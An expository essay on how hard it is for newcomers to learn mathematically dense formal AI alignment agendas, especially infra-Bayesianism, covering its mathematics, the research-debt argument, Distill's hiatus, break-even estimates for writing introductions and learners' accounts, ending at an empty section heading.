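# The cost of learning mathematically dense alignment research, and its effect on progress

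## What formal alignment research asks a newcomer to learn

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Most alignment researchers run experiments in which they train a model, test its behaviour and change the training. A smaller group works mainly with definitions and proofs. They try to state mathematically what an agent is, what it would take for an agent to act in someone's interest, and when one can trust a learning process to produce such an agent. Their research programmes are formal alignment agendas, meaning attempts to make AI systems safe using definitions and theorems about agents, learning or neural networks.

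Newcomers need time and prior mathematics before they can contribute new work to one of these agendas. Some agendas require months of study, which few people have completed. Better explanations, exercises and fellowships might reduce these requirements, but how much depends first on what newcomers have to learn.

### Why some researchers want theorems

*SLT for AI Safety* (2025) notes that two models can behave alike on everything their training covers and still act differently after deployment. Testing therefore can't settle what a system will do in situations nobody tried, whereas a theorem could in principle cover those situations too. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads one of the formal agendas, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that mathematics helps clear up confusion about what a learning system does in a world too complex for it to model. She also said that anyone who wants alignment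 to be provable, even in a simplified model, must deal with that complexity somewhere in the proof. Jesse Hoogland, who directs the nonprofit Timaeus, writes in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) that people needed a scientific understanding of steam engines to prevent disasters with them, and he thinks AI is in a similar position.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) shows what such a theorem might look like. It starts from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of how well a learner can do after seeing a limited number of examples, and replaces single examples with proxies. Each proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, with its own loss function, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable loss. A guarantee then gives the number of proxies a learner must see before it does well on unseen ones. The guarantee holds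 only if the family of proxies represents the intended objective, and the designers must ensure that it does. All formal agendas share this limit, because a proof about a model applies to the real system only as far as the model fits it.

### Three agendas and their mathematics

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for an agent to have goals, hold beliefs and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Standard theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it, cannot store an accurate model of it and must reason about herself as part of it.

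Analyzing Emmy's situation soon requires logic. Suppose an agent that knows its own source code can take five dollars or ten, and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the five. P would then be true, and its second half would be trivially true because the agent never takes the ten. The agent can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove such a statement can also prove P. So an agent with enough time finds the proof and takes five dollars. Following this argument requires some provability logic, and the wider field also uses decision theory, probability and computability theory.

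The learning-theoretic agenda is Kosoy's programme to prove guarantees about aligned agents. According to the *Agent Foundations* page of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with alignment researchers, the agenda aims to develop a mathematical account of general intelligence and value alignment using computational learning theory and algorithmic information theory. Its typical result is a regret bound. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent collects and the reward it could have collected if it had known the correct hypothesis from the start. If regret over T rounds grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and in this precise sense the agent learns. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) proves a bound that grows roughly as the square root of T for an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. A reader of such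 papers needs probability, reinforcement learning theory and computational complexity, with linear algebra throughout.

Singular learning theory is Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models such as neural networks, which alignment researchers apply to study how training shapes a network. A model is singular if, for example, many parameter settings give the same function, and *Patterning* (2026) notes that deep networks are singular. A toy model has two parameters, a and b, that affect the output only through their product. If the data fix the product at 2, then (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, ½) all fit equally well. The theory measures this freedom with the learning coefficient λ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that the volume of settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε to the power λ.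 If the data determined both parameters, λ would be half the number of parameters, which is 1, but the one free direction lowers it to ½. Harder cases arise where solution sets cross. If the product must be 0, the solutions form two lines that meet at the origin, where the quadratic approximation of classical statistics fails. Watanabe handles such points in general with Hironaka's resolution theorem from algebraic geometry, together with zeta functions, Schwartz distributions and empirical process theory. He calls getting from this mathematics back to statistics "an extremely difficult journey" on his page *Singular Learning Theory*.

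### Infra-Bayesianism as a specimen

Infra-Bayesianism is the part of the learning-theoretic agenda that Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor. They presented it in August 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy, Appel and their readers have provided more evidence about how hard it is to learn than exists for any other formal agenda.

It addresses non-realizability, where the true environment is not among the hypotheses an agent can consider. A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over a set of hypotheses and updates as evidence arrives. The theorems guaranteeing that its predictions converge on what happens apply only if the true environment is in that set. Brittany Gelb gives an example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). An agent assumes that it is watching independent flips of a coin with a fixed, unknown bias, but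 the sequence runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The share of heads keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, so at the end of each run the agent gives a probability of roughly two thirds to the outcome that never appears in the next run. Each run is twice as long as the one before, so the agent stays wrong for longer each time.

Kosoy and Appel regard this as the normal condition of an AI system in the real world, because the world contains the system itself and other agents at least as complex. A commenter on Gelb's post doubted part of the argument, pointing out that a learner can sometimes identify the right hypothesis without being able to compute it. He gave the example of two intractable functions on graphs that a single well-chosen query can tell apart. The person who replied accepted the example but called such cases contrived, arguing that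 no hypothesis class that people could write down and a machine could learn would contain an exact description of the universe.

Infra-Bayesianism addresses this problem by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits and the hypothesis that every second bit is zero. Mathematically, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that make those bits zero, whatever they imply about the others. The agent keeps the whole set, because averaging it into one distribution would add predictions about bits the agent knows nothing about. It then rates each plan by its worst expected result within the set. A closed, convex set of distributions like this one is called a credal set, an older idea from imprecise probability.

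A coin shows what changes. Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of heads, p, lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet that pays 1 on heads has an expected value of p, which is 0.4 in the worst case. A bet that pays 1 on tails has an expected value of 1 − p, and its worst case is also 0.4, reached when p is 0.6. Together the two bets pay 1 however the coin lands, so the pair is worth exactly 1, although the separate values add up to 0.8. No single coin is worst for both bets. In ordinary probability the value of a sum is always the sum of the values, and students rely on that rule so often that they stop noticing it. Here it fails. The value of a payoff f is

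$$E(f) = \min_{0.4 \le p \le 0.6}\,[\,p\,f(\text{heads}) + (1-p)\,f(\text{tails})\,],$$

which is a concave function of f where an ordinary expectation is linear. Kosoy works through the same effect with an urn in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), where complementary bets on an urn of unknown composition are each worth less than the same bets on an urn known to be half red. Many people bet in just this way, and no single prior explains why.

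So far a reader needs only school algebra. The harder mathematics begins when the agent has to learn from what it sees. In an example from the 2020 introduction, a fair coin falls in view of the agent, which then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible sets of rules, and the agent has no basis for giving either a probability. Under COPY it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under REVERSE HEADS it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails; when the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" on tails is plainly right. For the other case, the expected rewards before the flip are these:

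| Plan for when the coin shows heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails". Now the coin shows heads, and the agent updates by discarding the branch that did not happen. Either answer now earns 1 under one set of rules and 0 under the other, so both have a worst case of 0 and the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan. Kosoy and Appel fix this by attaching to each distribution the expected reward from the discarded branch, here 0.5 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. They also leave the remaining probability at one half instead of immediately scaling it back up to 1. With those two changes, the agent recovers the numbers in the table and says "tails". A rescaled distribution plus a constant is called an a-measure, and an infradistribution is a suitable set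 of a-measures.

In the full theory the agent faces an endless series of actions and observations where the example has one coin, and four branches of university mathematics come in:

- Measure theory is necessary because a single infinite history will usually have probability zero, so the agent has to assign probability to sets of histories. After an update the weights also no longer sum to 1.
- Topology settles whether a worst case exists at all. If the coin's chance of heads lay strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, no permitted coin would attain the value 0.4. For infinite histories one must also decide when two distributions count as close, and the theory uses a notion under which distributions that agree for a very long time and then diverge are near each other.
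- Functional analysis treats an expectation as a function that takes payoffs as its inputs. Ordinary distributions correspond to linear functions of this kind and infradistributions to concave ones.
- Convex analysis connects the two pictures. A set containing only the coins 0.4 and 0.6 gives every bet the same worst-case value as the whole interval, so the theory needs a rule for choosing one standard set among equivalent ones, and a duality theorem to show that the set and the concave function carry the same information.

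### Four parts of the entry cost

General mathematical skill, above all the ability to find and write proofs, takes the longest to acquire. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, asked applicants for experience of proving non-trivial original theorems and planned to send them a test. She did not insist on credentials, but described the typical applicant as a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science. One commenter on *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, a problem sheet from 2022, warned that people without that training might think they had proved something when they had not.

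The second part is background theory that exists independently of alignment and is already taught at universities. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes about fifteen books before it reaches research papers, on subjects from computational complexity and functional analysis to category theory and bandit algorithms. The reading load is smaller than that number suggests, because she recommends only particular chapters of most of the books, and she says she has not read all of them from cover to cover. There is still a lot to learn. *Announcement: Learning Theory Online Course* describes six weeks of lectures, at four hours a week, for people at the level of a mathematics major, and the course is meant to cover only the first part of the route to infra-Bayesianism.

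A newcomer then has to learn the agenda's own notation and results, which no university course covers. Later material builds on earlier material. In a follow-up post, Kosoy and Appel call the earlier "Basic Inframeasure Theory" a "mandatory prerequisite". Some terms have also changed. What the 2020 posts call crisp infradistributions are now called credal sets, belief functions are now causal laws, and imprecise bandits are now robust bandits, so someone reading work from different years has to learn more than one name for the same concept.

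To choose what to work on, a newcomer also has to know which problems are open, which are within reach and which would matter if solved. Researchers carry much of this knowledge in their heads. A reader of the 2022 problem sheet asked whether a list of open and tractable problems existed anywhere. In 2025 Vinayak Pathak asked to see the project list for Kosoy's programme before he put time into applying, and she added examples to her post. Pathak is now her co-author on the 2026 bandits paper. His case shows that an able candidate wanted such a list, though it doesn't show that the examples led to the collaboration.

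The proportions vary between agendas. For its singular learning theory stream, MATS expects applicants to theoretical projects to have research experience in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and applicants to empirical projects to have both research and machine-learning engineering experience. It does not expect them to know the theory already; those who pass the first round read up on it then. Someone who can measure a learning coefficient in a trained network can do useful work long before understanding the resolution of singularities. Infra-Bayesianism offered hardly any similar opportunity until May 2026, when *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presented the theory's first proof-of-concept implementation.

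### Difficulty in the subject and difficulty in the writing

Some of the difficulty of learning formal alignment research is inherent in the subject and would remain even with the best possible teacher. The rest comes from how researchers have written the subject up, and better exposition could remove it. Chris Olah and Shan Carter use the term "research debt" for the explanatory work that a field has left undone. The two kinds of difficulty feel the same to a reader who is stuck. As a rough test, a difficulty is avoidable if another account can help the same reader understand the same theorem with less work.

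Kosoy and Appel have acknowledged both kinds. In 2020 they warned that their posts required "loading a tower of novel concepts that build on each other into your head", as a mathematics textbook does. They later added a note saying they no longer recommend the sequence as an introduction, because its notation is obsolete and they did not write it with teaching in mind. Readers had made similar complaints, and newer introductions exist.

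A reader of *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, one of the attempts at re-explanation, knew some linear algebra but no measure theory, and asked whether the heavy mathematics was necessary. Could one not keep a set of distributions, drop those that the evidence rules out and choose by the worst case among the rest? That is the whole idea for a single decision like the coin bets, but it fails at the update, as the COPY example shows, and any correct explanation has to include the extra constant. The topology can be avoided in simple cases. Aryal and colleagues restrict themselves to problems with finitely many outcomes, where an infradistribution reduces to a finite list of a-measures, the corners of the set, and the update to a line of arithmetic. A second-year student could follow this version, but a student who stops there cannot yet prove anything about an agent that learns over an unlimited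 future, and the agenda's goal is to prove such theorems. A simpler account of a special case may therefore help people understand infra-Bayesianism a good deal more than it helps them contribute to it.

Some material also becomes easier to explain as research advances. The 2020 posts handled predictors, agents that forecast one's choice and reward or punish it in advance, with a "Nirvana trick", which gives the agent being predicted infinite reward if a forecast ever proves false. An agent that plans for the worst case then ignores false forecasts, since infinite reward is never the worst case. By the time of the AXRP interview, Kosoy and Appel had found that they could represent a false forecast as an impossible event, using an empty set of distributions. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the infinite reward follows from the definitions. Appel later wrote that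 the trick had begun as a "weird hack that happens to work", and that he could now explain much of the theory better from scratch. Nobody could have written the cleaner explanation in 2020, because nobody had yet done the mathematics behind it. Some of what now looks like poor exposition was unfinished research, and only someone able to do that research could have improved it.

The four things a newcomer must learn differ in how much time better exposition could save. Writers can do little to improve general mathematical skill beyond offering practice, and for background theory they can mostly just point out which chapters to skip. A good textbook would save the most time on an agenda's own notation and results. A list of open problems is easy to write and quick to read, though it goes out of date, and the judgement of which problems are worth a year of work is harder to convey in writing.

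## The argument that unexplained research slows a field

Better exposition could remove some of the effort of learning the field, but writing it takes time, and in a small field the writer could usually be doing research instead. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) is the best-known argument for spending that time. It discusses mathematics and machine learning in general, and alignment researchers later adopted its vocabulary.

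### Debt and interpretive labour

The name comes from programming. Programmers take on technical debt when they write code that works now but makes later changes harder. Olah and Carter think researchers do the same when they publish a result and move on before anyone has made it easy to understand. LessWrong's *Distillation and pedagogy* reproduces their list of the forms this debt takes:

- Poor exposition: an important idea has no good explanation, so every reader has to struggle through it separately.
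- Undigested ideas: most ideas start rough and become far easier once people find the right analogies and language for them, but often nobody does this work. The "Nirvana trick" of 2020 was at this stage.
- Bad abstractions and notation: a field gets stuck with its first formalism even when a better one is available. Their example is electric charge, where an object with extra electrons counts as negative.
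- Noise: researchers face so many badly explained papers that they can't easily tell which ones to read. Olah and Carter believe that experts feel the debt mainly in this form.

Noise is probably a minor problem for someone learning infra-Bayesianism, since few people publish on it. Newcomers have complained about the other three problems.

Olah and Carter use the term "interpretive labour" for the work of getting an idea from one person to another. The explainer can do most of this work or leave it to the reader. Because one explanation can have many readers, an hour of the explainer's time may save readers far more than an hour in total. Olah gives the example of his own blog, where an average post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours.

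A short formula expresses the same point for a group of N researchers who all want to follow each other's work. Each spends *a* hours explaining their own ideas and *b* hours understanding each colleague's, so the cost per person is roughly

$$a + bN.$$

If writing a paper takes effort *a*, and understanding it takes each other member of a group of N people effort *b*, the total is *a* + *b*(N − 1). Each new member adds *b* to the total, while *a* stays the same. Explaining the work carefully raises *a* and lowers *b*.

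The effect can be large, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose each researcher produces one write-up a year and has 400 hours for writing it and reading other people's. If a rough write-up takes 40 hours to write and 20 hours for each colleague to understand, everyone can keep up with 18 colleagues. If a careful one takes 100 hours to write and 5 hours for each colleague to understand, everyone can keep up with 60. But in a group of five, both kinds take 120 hours per person, and in a smaller group careful write-ups take more time than they save.

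Researchers specialise when keeping up with everyone's work takes too much effort. Olah and Carter describe this as a defence mechanism, and economists who study the "burden of knowledge" have described a similar narrowing across science. Specialising keeps each person's reading manageable, but it splits the field into groups that struggle to build on one another's work.

*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from two mathematical models in which researchers either produce new knowledge or absorb what others have produced. Adding researchers brings diminishing returns in how fast knowledge advances, and the models suggest that people should spend more of their time absorbing as the community grows. The models are deliberately simple, and no one has fitted them to alignment research. If they apply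 to it at all, they imply that the few people working on one formal agenda should spend a larger share of their time on new work than people in a large field.

### Why explaining takes a researcher

Olah and Carter argue that a good explanation often transforms an idea rather than just polishing it, and that this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. So one textbook author can't explain a whole field this way, because nobody has the energy to rework every idea in it. People who don't understand the research can't do the work either.

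A case from set theory supports this argument. In 1963 Paul Cohen introduced forcing, a technique for proving that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle certain questions about infinite sets. Chow (2007), in *A beginner's guide to forcing*, wrote that after nearly fifty years forcing was still a mystery to the vast majority of mathematicians, although many textbooks gave complete and correct proofs. He called the task of explaining it an "open exposition problem", by analogy with an open research problem. To solve it, someone would have to motivate every step so well that students felt they could have found the results themselves. Chow said his own paper did not manage this.

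Working on an explanation can also turn up something new. *Distill Update 2018*, by the editors of the journal Distill, describes how Gabriel Goh made an interactive diagram for an article on momentum, a method for optimising functions faster. While turning his mental picture into a working diagram, he found gaps in his own thinking.

Lucy Keer, who left academic physics after her thesis, agrees in *Research debt, double distilled* (2017) that excellent explainers are probably rare, but thinks it would be very easy to improve on existing explanations. She suggests that people polish whatever half-decent notes they have and put them online. She is less concerned about the skill required than Olah and Carter are, but they can all be right. Someone who has just learned a subject can often make it easier for the next reader, but it took the people who invented the Nirvana trick to replace it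 with something cleaner.

In Olah and Carter's experience, most good researchers neglect explanation because they find it isn't worth taking time away from getting results. They doubt that researchers neglect it to look clever. People who would like to specialise in explaining have no career path, because their colleagues don't see explanations as real research contributions. *From Papers to Progress* (2026) finds a similar pattern in software engineering, where reviewers favour new techniques and hold syntheses to a higher standard, even when a synthesis would advance the field's understanding more.

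### The rise and pause of Distill

Distill was an attempt to fix the incentives. According to the encyclopedia entry *Distill (journal)*, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research established it in March 2017, and Olah and Carter were among its editors-in-chief. They hoped that universities would give people credit for explanations and interactive articles published in a peer-reviewed journal, and that more people would then write them.

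By August 2018 the journal had published 12 papers, which had over a million unique readers and averaged 23 citations each. But the editors were volunteers with research jobs, and helping an author with an article could take them 20 to 80 hours.

In *Distill Hiatus* (2021), published that July, the editors of the journal Distill announced a one-year pause and warned that it might become indefinite. They no longer believed their original theory, because they thought open-minded institutions took good explanations seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones ignored them even in a journal. They had also come to think that authors were held back less by the lack of a venue than by the effort of producing such articles and the unusual mix of scientific and design skills required. Several volunteers had burned out, which the editors blamed partly on having to mentor authors and then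 decide whether to reject their work.

Oderinwale (2025) observes in *Distilling Research at Scale* that nearly four years later the journal was still on hiatus and had no successor. Each article had needed a subject specialist, a visualisation expert and a web developer, and the team never made its methods easy for others to copy.

Distill's history supports what Olah and Carter said about how hard it is to explain research well, but it is evidence against their hope that recognition from a journal would lead many more people to do it. A written introduction to a formal agenda would take less work than a Distill article because it needs no web developer. It would still need a subject specialist, and very few people know infra-Bayesianism well enough to write one.

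Readership and citations also measure attention, and a popular explanation might not lead to new research. A figure from 2018 is more direct evidence. Some Distill articles linked to notebooks, which let readers rerun and change the experiments in a web browser. About 6,000 people opened one, or roughly 3% of those who viewed the articles. Opening a notebook takes one click, so the share who ran a new experiment must have been smaller. However, Distill had a broad and often casual audience, and someone trying to learn infra-Bayesianism is more likely to persist.

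### When an introduction pays for itself

Suppose, for illustration, that an introduction to a formal agenda takes 400 hours to write and saves 100 hours for each reader who would otherwise have worked through the original papers. With four such readers, the time saved equals the time spent writing. Three readers would leave a net loss of 100 hours, and fifty would give a net saving of 4,600.

Some readers will give up. If half finish and the rest save nothing, the break-even point rises from four readers to eight. The purpose of the introduction is to get new research done, so the conversion rate, the share of finishers who go on to publish new work in the agenda, matters too. The table uses an assumed rate of one in ten.

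| | 3 serious readers | 50 serious readers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved if half finish | 150 | 2,500 |
| Balance after 400 hours of writing | −250 | +2,100 |
| Expected new authors | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| Writing hours per new author | about 2,700 | 160 |

Writing an introduction takes about a month of full-time work per new author for the larger agenda and nearly a year and a half for the smaller one. Both figures are too favourable because they credit the introduction with every new author, including any who would have become authors without it.

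The number of people who learn an agenda depends partly on how well it is explained, so writing an introduction can be worthwhile even for an agenda as small as infra-Bayesianism. Suppose an introduction takes 400 hours to write and reduces the time needed to learn the agenda from 300 hours to 200. Three people would have spent 300 hours learning it from the original papers, and another nine would spend 200 hours but not 300. The first three save 300 hours between them, which is less than the introduction took to write. For each of the other nine, learning the agenda is worth between 200 and 300 hours, so they gain up to 100 hours each after subtracting the 200 they spend. If they gain 50 hours on average, that adds 450 hours, and the total benefit is 350 hours more than the time spent writing.

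The number of current readers is therefore a poor guide to whether an introduction is worth writing, since an agenda that is hard to learn will have few readers even if many people would like to learn it. But an introduction also takes up its readers' time. The nine newcomers spend up to 1,800 hours studying and, at the rates in the table, yield an expected 0.45 new authors. Most of the time spent finding out whether they can contribute is theirs, compared with the writer's 400 hours.

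### Reasons to doubt the argument

An introduction to a young research agenda may be out of date before enough people have read it. Nate Soares made a version of this objection in *2018 Update*, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to keep most of its new research private. He then headed MIRI, a nonprofit that was working on agent foundations. Soares (2018) was partly worried that MIRI's ideas might help people build more capable AI, but he also saw little use in sharing "half-confused thoughts" widely. He compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could safely skip until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations.

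The objection has some force. An introduction that takes 400 hours to write saves readers only 200 if it stays current for two years and attracts one serious reader a year, and much of the terminology of infra-Bayesianism has changed since 2020. But Soares says that Maxwell got to his equations by reading Faraday, so at least one outsider needed the rough version. Researchers working on a young agenda can also write something that takes less time than a full introduction. Lecture notes that take 40 hours to write and save each reader 20 hours make up for the time spent on them after two readers, and their author loses little work if the theory changes the next year.

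A related worry is that only the founders can write the introduction, and their time is the agenda's scarcest resource. If an hour of a founder's time is worth five of a newcomer's, a founder who writes the introduction alone needs 20 readers to break even. If a newcomer instead writes for 360 hours and the founder helps for 40, six readers are enough. Forty hours is within the range that Distill's editors reported, although they spent much of that time on design and writing, while a founder would mainly correct mathematics. This also requires a newcomer who already understands the theory well enough to write about it.

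MIRI's decision to work in private gives a little evidence about whether skipping exposition speeds up research. Soares expected that researchers would reach important insights faster if they concentrated on research and made exposition a secondary priority. He accepted that MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers and would get less outside feedback. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted him as saying that the main project he had hoped for had "largely failed", in part because it was moving too slowly. He didn't know whether the cause was its execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The failure therefore doesn't support the claim that researchers make faster progress when they skip exposition, though it doesn't show that privacy slowed the work down either.

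Some researchers see an advantage in difficulty, because it keeps out people who couldn't contribute anyway. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has elsewhere called for more explainers, wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that progress on the hard core of the problem takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a "physics postdoc". He had tried training people without this background and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He also thinks the field already selects for easy problems, because newcomers who choose them have something to show funders and stay, while those who take on hard problems get nowhere and leave. Making an agenda easier to learn might then fill it with people who work only on its easy parts.

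One reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is people sensibly prioritising problems they can solve, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Even if Wentworth is right about the ability required, it doesn't follow that obscure writing is a good way to select for it. Poor notation puts off strong mathematicians as well as weak ones, and may put off the strong ones more, since they have other interesting problems to work on. Those who persist may have more free time, or know a founder who can answer their questions. Kosoy's planned test for applicants to her mentorship programme would measure ability much more directly. Wentworth's point about years of study does limit the benefits of exposition, because an introduction to infra-Bayesianism can't teach people in a few weeks how to find proofs.

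An introduction can save readers time without leading to new results. Chow says that existing textbooks on forcing, though obscure, let readers start proving their own independence results fairly quickly. Readers learn to use forcing as a black box, without seeing how anyone could have thought of it, so people could contribute to that field without the understanding that the best explanations provide. If infra-Bayesianism is similar, a newcomer might get more from exercises and a list of usable theorems than from an account that makes the whole theory feel natural. It is also possible, and easier to imagine, that a reader finishes a clear introduction with a good grasp of why worst-case planning makes sense but no idea how to prove a regret bound.

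Olah and Carter would answer that clear explanations also help people think, including those who write them, as with Goh's diagram. William Thurston's account of two fields of mathematics he worked in is another reason to expect communication to affect how many people contribute. But neither point establishes what share of finishers go on to publish, and the break-even calculation depends heavily on that share. If it is one in a hundred, the agenda with fifty readers needs 1,600 hours of writing per new author, ten times the figure in the table.

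Newcomers who learn an existing framework may stop inventing others. Soares notes that people working alone or in isolated places have often done early-stage science. He suggests that isolation helped them develop new ways of dividing up a subject, because they didn't have to keep translating their ideas into everyone else's language. Attention can also settle on older work as a field grows. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2024) models citations in a literature that expands exponentially, where papers that already have citations attract more of them. In this model, established papers keep a disproportionate share of attention, and new research loses influence.

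That model describes the growth of the whole scientific literature, and conditions are very different in an agenda with a handful of authors. A clear account may even make a framework easier to leave, because readers can see which assumptions the results depend on and decide which to drop. Someone who has spent a year deciphering the same theory has more reason to stay with it. But if several agendas compete for the same few mathematicians, the one with the best textbook could attract most of them whether or not it is the most promising.

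### What the argument predicts

*The benefits of distillation in research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to alignment and predicts that explanations will speed up research and let newcomers start sooner. Its author expects part of the gain to come from researchers borrowing ideas across agendas. In an invented example, someone stuck on a problem in infra-Bayesianism takes a more useful framing from work on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. The author offers no data and has only "shallow confidence" in the estimate of how much faster research would go.

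Stated so that evidence could count against them, the predictions are these:

- More entrants. After a good explanation appears, more people should start studying the agenda seriously, and a larger share should get as far as its open problems. Completed exercises and informed questions are evidence of this. Page views are not.
- More new authors. People who had not worked with the founders before should begin to publish new results in the agenda, at a higher rate than earlier. Some would have done so anyway, so a programme that picks strong applicants can't take credit for everything they later publish.
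- Faster results. The agenda as a whole should solve its open problems sooner, after subtracting whatever the founders would have done with the time they spent explaining. This is the hardest prediction to test, because theorems differ so much in importance and because AI-written proofs could speed up an agenda that had attracted nobody new.

If only the number of entrants rises, the explanations have made more people aware of the work without adding to it. New readers may appear within weeks, but a newcomer who needs months to learn the theory and more months to prove something could hardly publish in the first year. An early lack of new authors is therefore only weak evidence against the argument. Several years without any would be much stronger evidence.

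If a better introduction brought an agenda many new readers but no new authors, the obstacle all along was probably that its readers lacked the skill to write proofs, or that it had no open problems within a newcomer's reach.

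## Reports from people who tried to learn infra-Bayesianism

Several people have publicly described trying to learn infra-Bayesianism, including Abram Demski, who wanted to use it in his own research, and David Matolcsi, a mathematician who spent a fellowship on it. Their accounts are the most direct evidence of how the effort of learning it affects people, although they come from a handful of volunteers.

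Nobody who has written about learning infra-Bayesianism did it in anything close to the four or so hours it would take to read the main posts and proofs. LessWrong's index, *Infra-Bayesianism*, gives reading times of 14, 29 and 39 minutes for the first three posts of the 2020 sequence, and the five posts of proofs would take another two and a half hours. Readers' votes also fall quickly, from 111 points for the introduction to 41 for the second post and 22 for the third. Votes are a poor measure of who finished reading, and later parts of a series often get fewer, but the pattern fits what readers reported.

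### Where readers got stuck

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, wrote a guide to the sequence in January 2021, about five months after it appeared. He found the posts "really dense", though he said Kosoy and Appel were very good at providing intuition. He attributed the density to the complexity of the theory and to connections with earlier research that the posts left implicit or mentioned only briefly.

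One more sentence could have removed some of Shimi's difficulties. The third post works with sets of a-measures over possible histories, and he was confused because it never states that these sets are infradistributions, the objects that the whole second post is devoted to defining. He also understood the Nirvana trick correctly only after he had grasped what causality meant in the posts, which took a lot of background, so he left the trick until late in his guide.

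The mathematics was a separate problem. Shimi didn't know enough measure theory and functional analysis to follow the posts without going back and forth between "twenty Wikipedia pages", and even then he had trouble. He got around this by assuming finitely many outcomes, which reduces the subject to linear algebra. He asked readers to take on trust one condition in the definition of an infradistribution, because he didn't know exactly where the theory needed it.

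Kosoy and Appel also answered all his questions, which is help that most readers lack. In one discussion Appel gave him a picture of the duality theorem, which links sets of a-measures to concave functions. The simplest case has a single outcome that pays an amount f between 0 and 1. An a-measure then gives the value mf + b for some numbers m and b, which is a straight line when plotted against f. For the lines 2f and ½ + ½f, the worst case is whichever line is lower, so its graph rises steeply until f reaches ⅓ and more gently after that. Adding more lines can make the graph smoother, but its slope never increases as f grows, which makes the function concave. In the other direction, collecting every line that lies on or above the graph recovers the set. The proof for infinitely many histories is long, but a reader who has seen the picture at least knows what it is supposed to establish.

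Shimi's guide did not solve the problem for everyone. In March 2022, Abram Demski's *Job Offering* advertised for someone to help communicate the theory. Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, valued infra-Bayesianism because it offered a systematic way to bound how bad an agent's decisions are, and bad decisions are what make an AI system dangerous. Logical induction, an earlier theory of reasoning under limited computing power, can bound how wrong an agent's predictions are, but he thought it was hard to derive a bound on decisions from that.

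Demski had talked to several people who "bounced off" the existing write-ups, and was tempted to conclude that nearly everyone did. He had worked carefully through the first three posts himself and gone back to his notes more than once, but still wasn't fluent enough to apply the ideas in his own work when they seemed relevant. His difficulty is stronger evidence that the material is hard to learn than a casual reader's complaint would be, because he was an experienced theorist who already believed in the agenda. He wanted to hire someone who could understand all the mathematics, edit well and judge how to present it. That person would probably write new explanations from the ground up and help with a textbook and exercises.

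The people who replied to Demski gave different reasons for giving up. One had read four posts, stopped, and forgotten that the sequence existed. When this reader tried again, they searched for lectures on "inframeasure theory", found none, and only then realised the posts were original research. They still couldn't say in words what an inframeasure was, and guessed that it might be a model containing infinitely many Bayesian agents.

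Someone who knew the theory well enough to teach it answered that an infradistribution is best thought of as a set of probability distributions with a good rule for updating, but couldn't remember why updating each distribution separately goes wrong, which is one of the theory's main motivations. One of the theory's creators replied that the agent would abandon plans it had been right to make, as in the COPY example. The creator added that economists had published an equivalent update rule in 1993, and doubted that the rule was as important as the first commenter had said, because good learning algorithms seemed to matter more.

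Another commenter asked for a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that conveyed the main insights, even if it lost some generality and rigour, because the available material was either very informal or required readers to get through a lot of machinery before reaching anything interesting. They also suggested a document made up only of examples, which would take less time and insight to write. The commenter had not yet read the technical parts, so these suggestions are better evidence of what would help someone start than of what would help them get through the proofs.

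A commenter with a mathematics background, who had once been excited about rigorous alignment work, also gave up on learning infra-Bayesianism. The commenter explained that it was hard to tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about. A better explanation of the mathematics would not fully answer this complaint, because readers also needed to know what the theory could do that other theories could not, and almost no one but Kosoy and Appel could tell them.

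Somebody later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who went on to produce anything, and received the answer "Yes".

### A mathematician's review after three months

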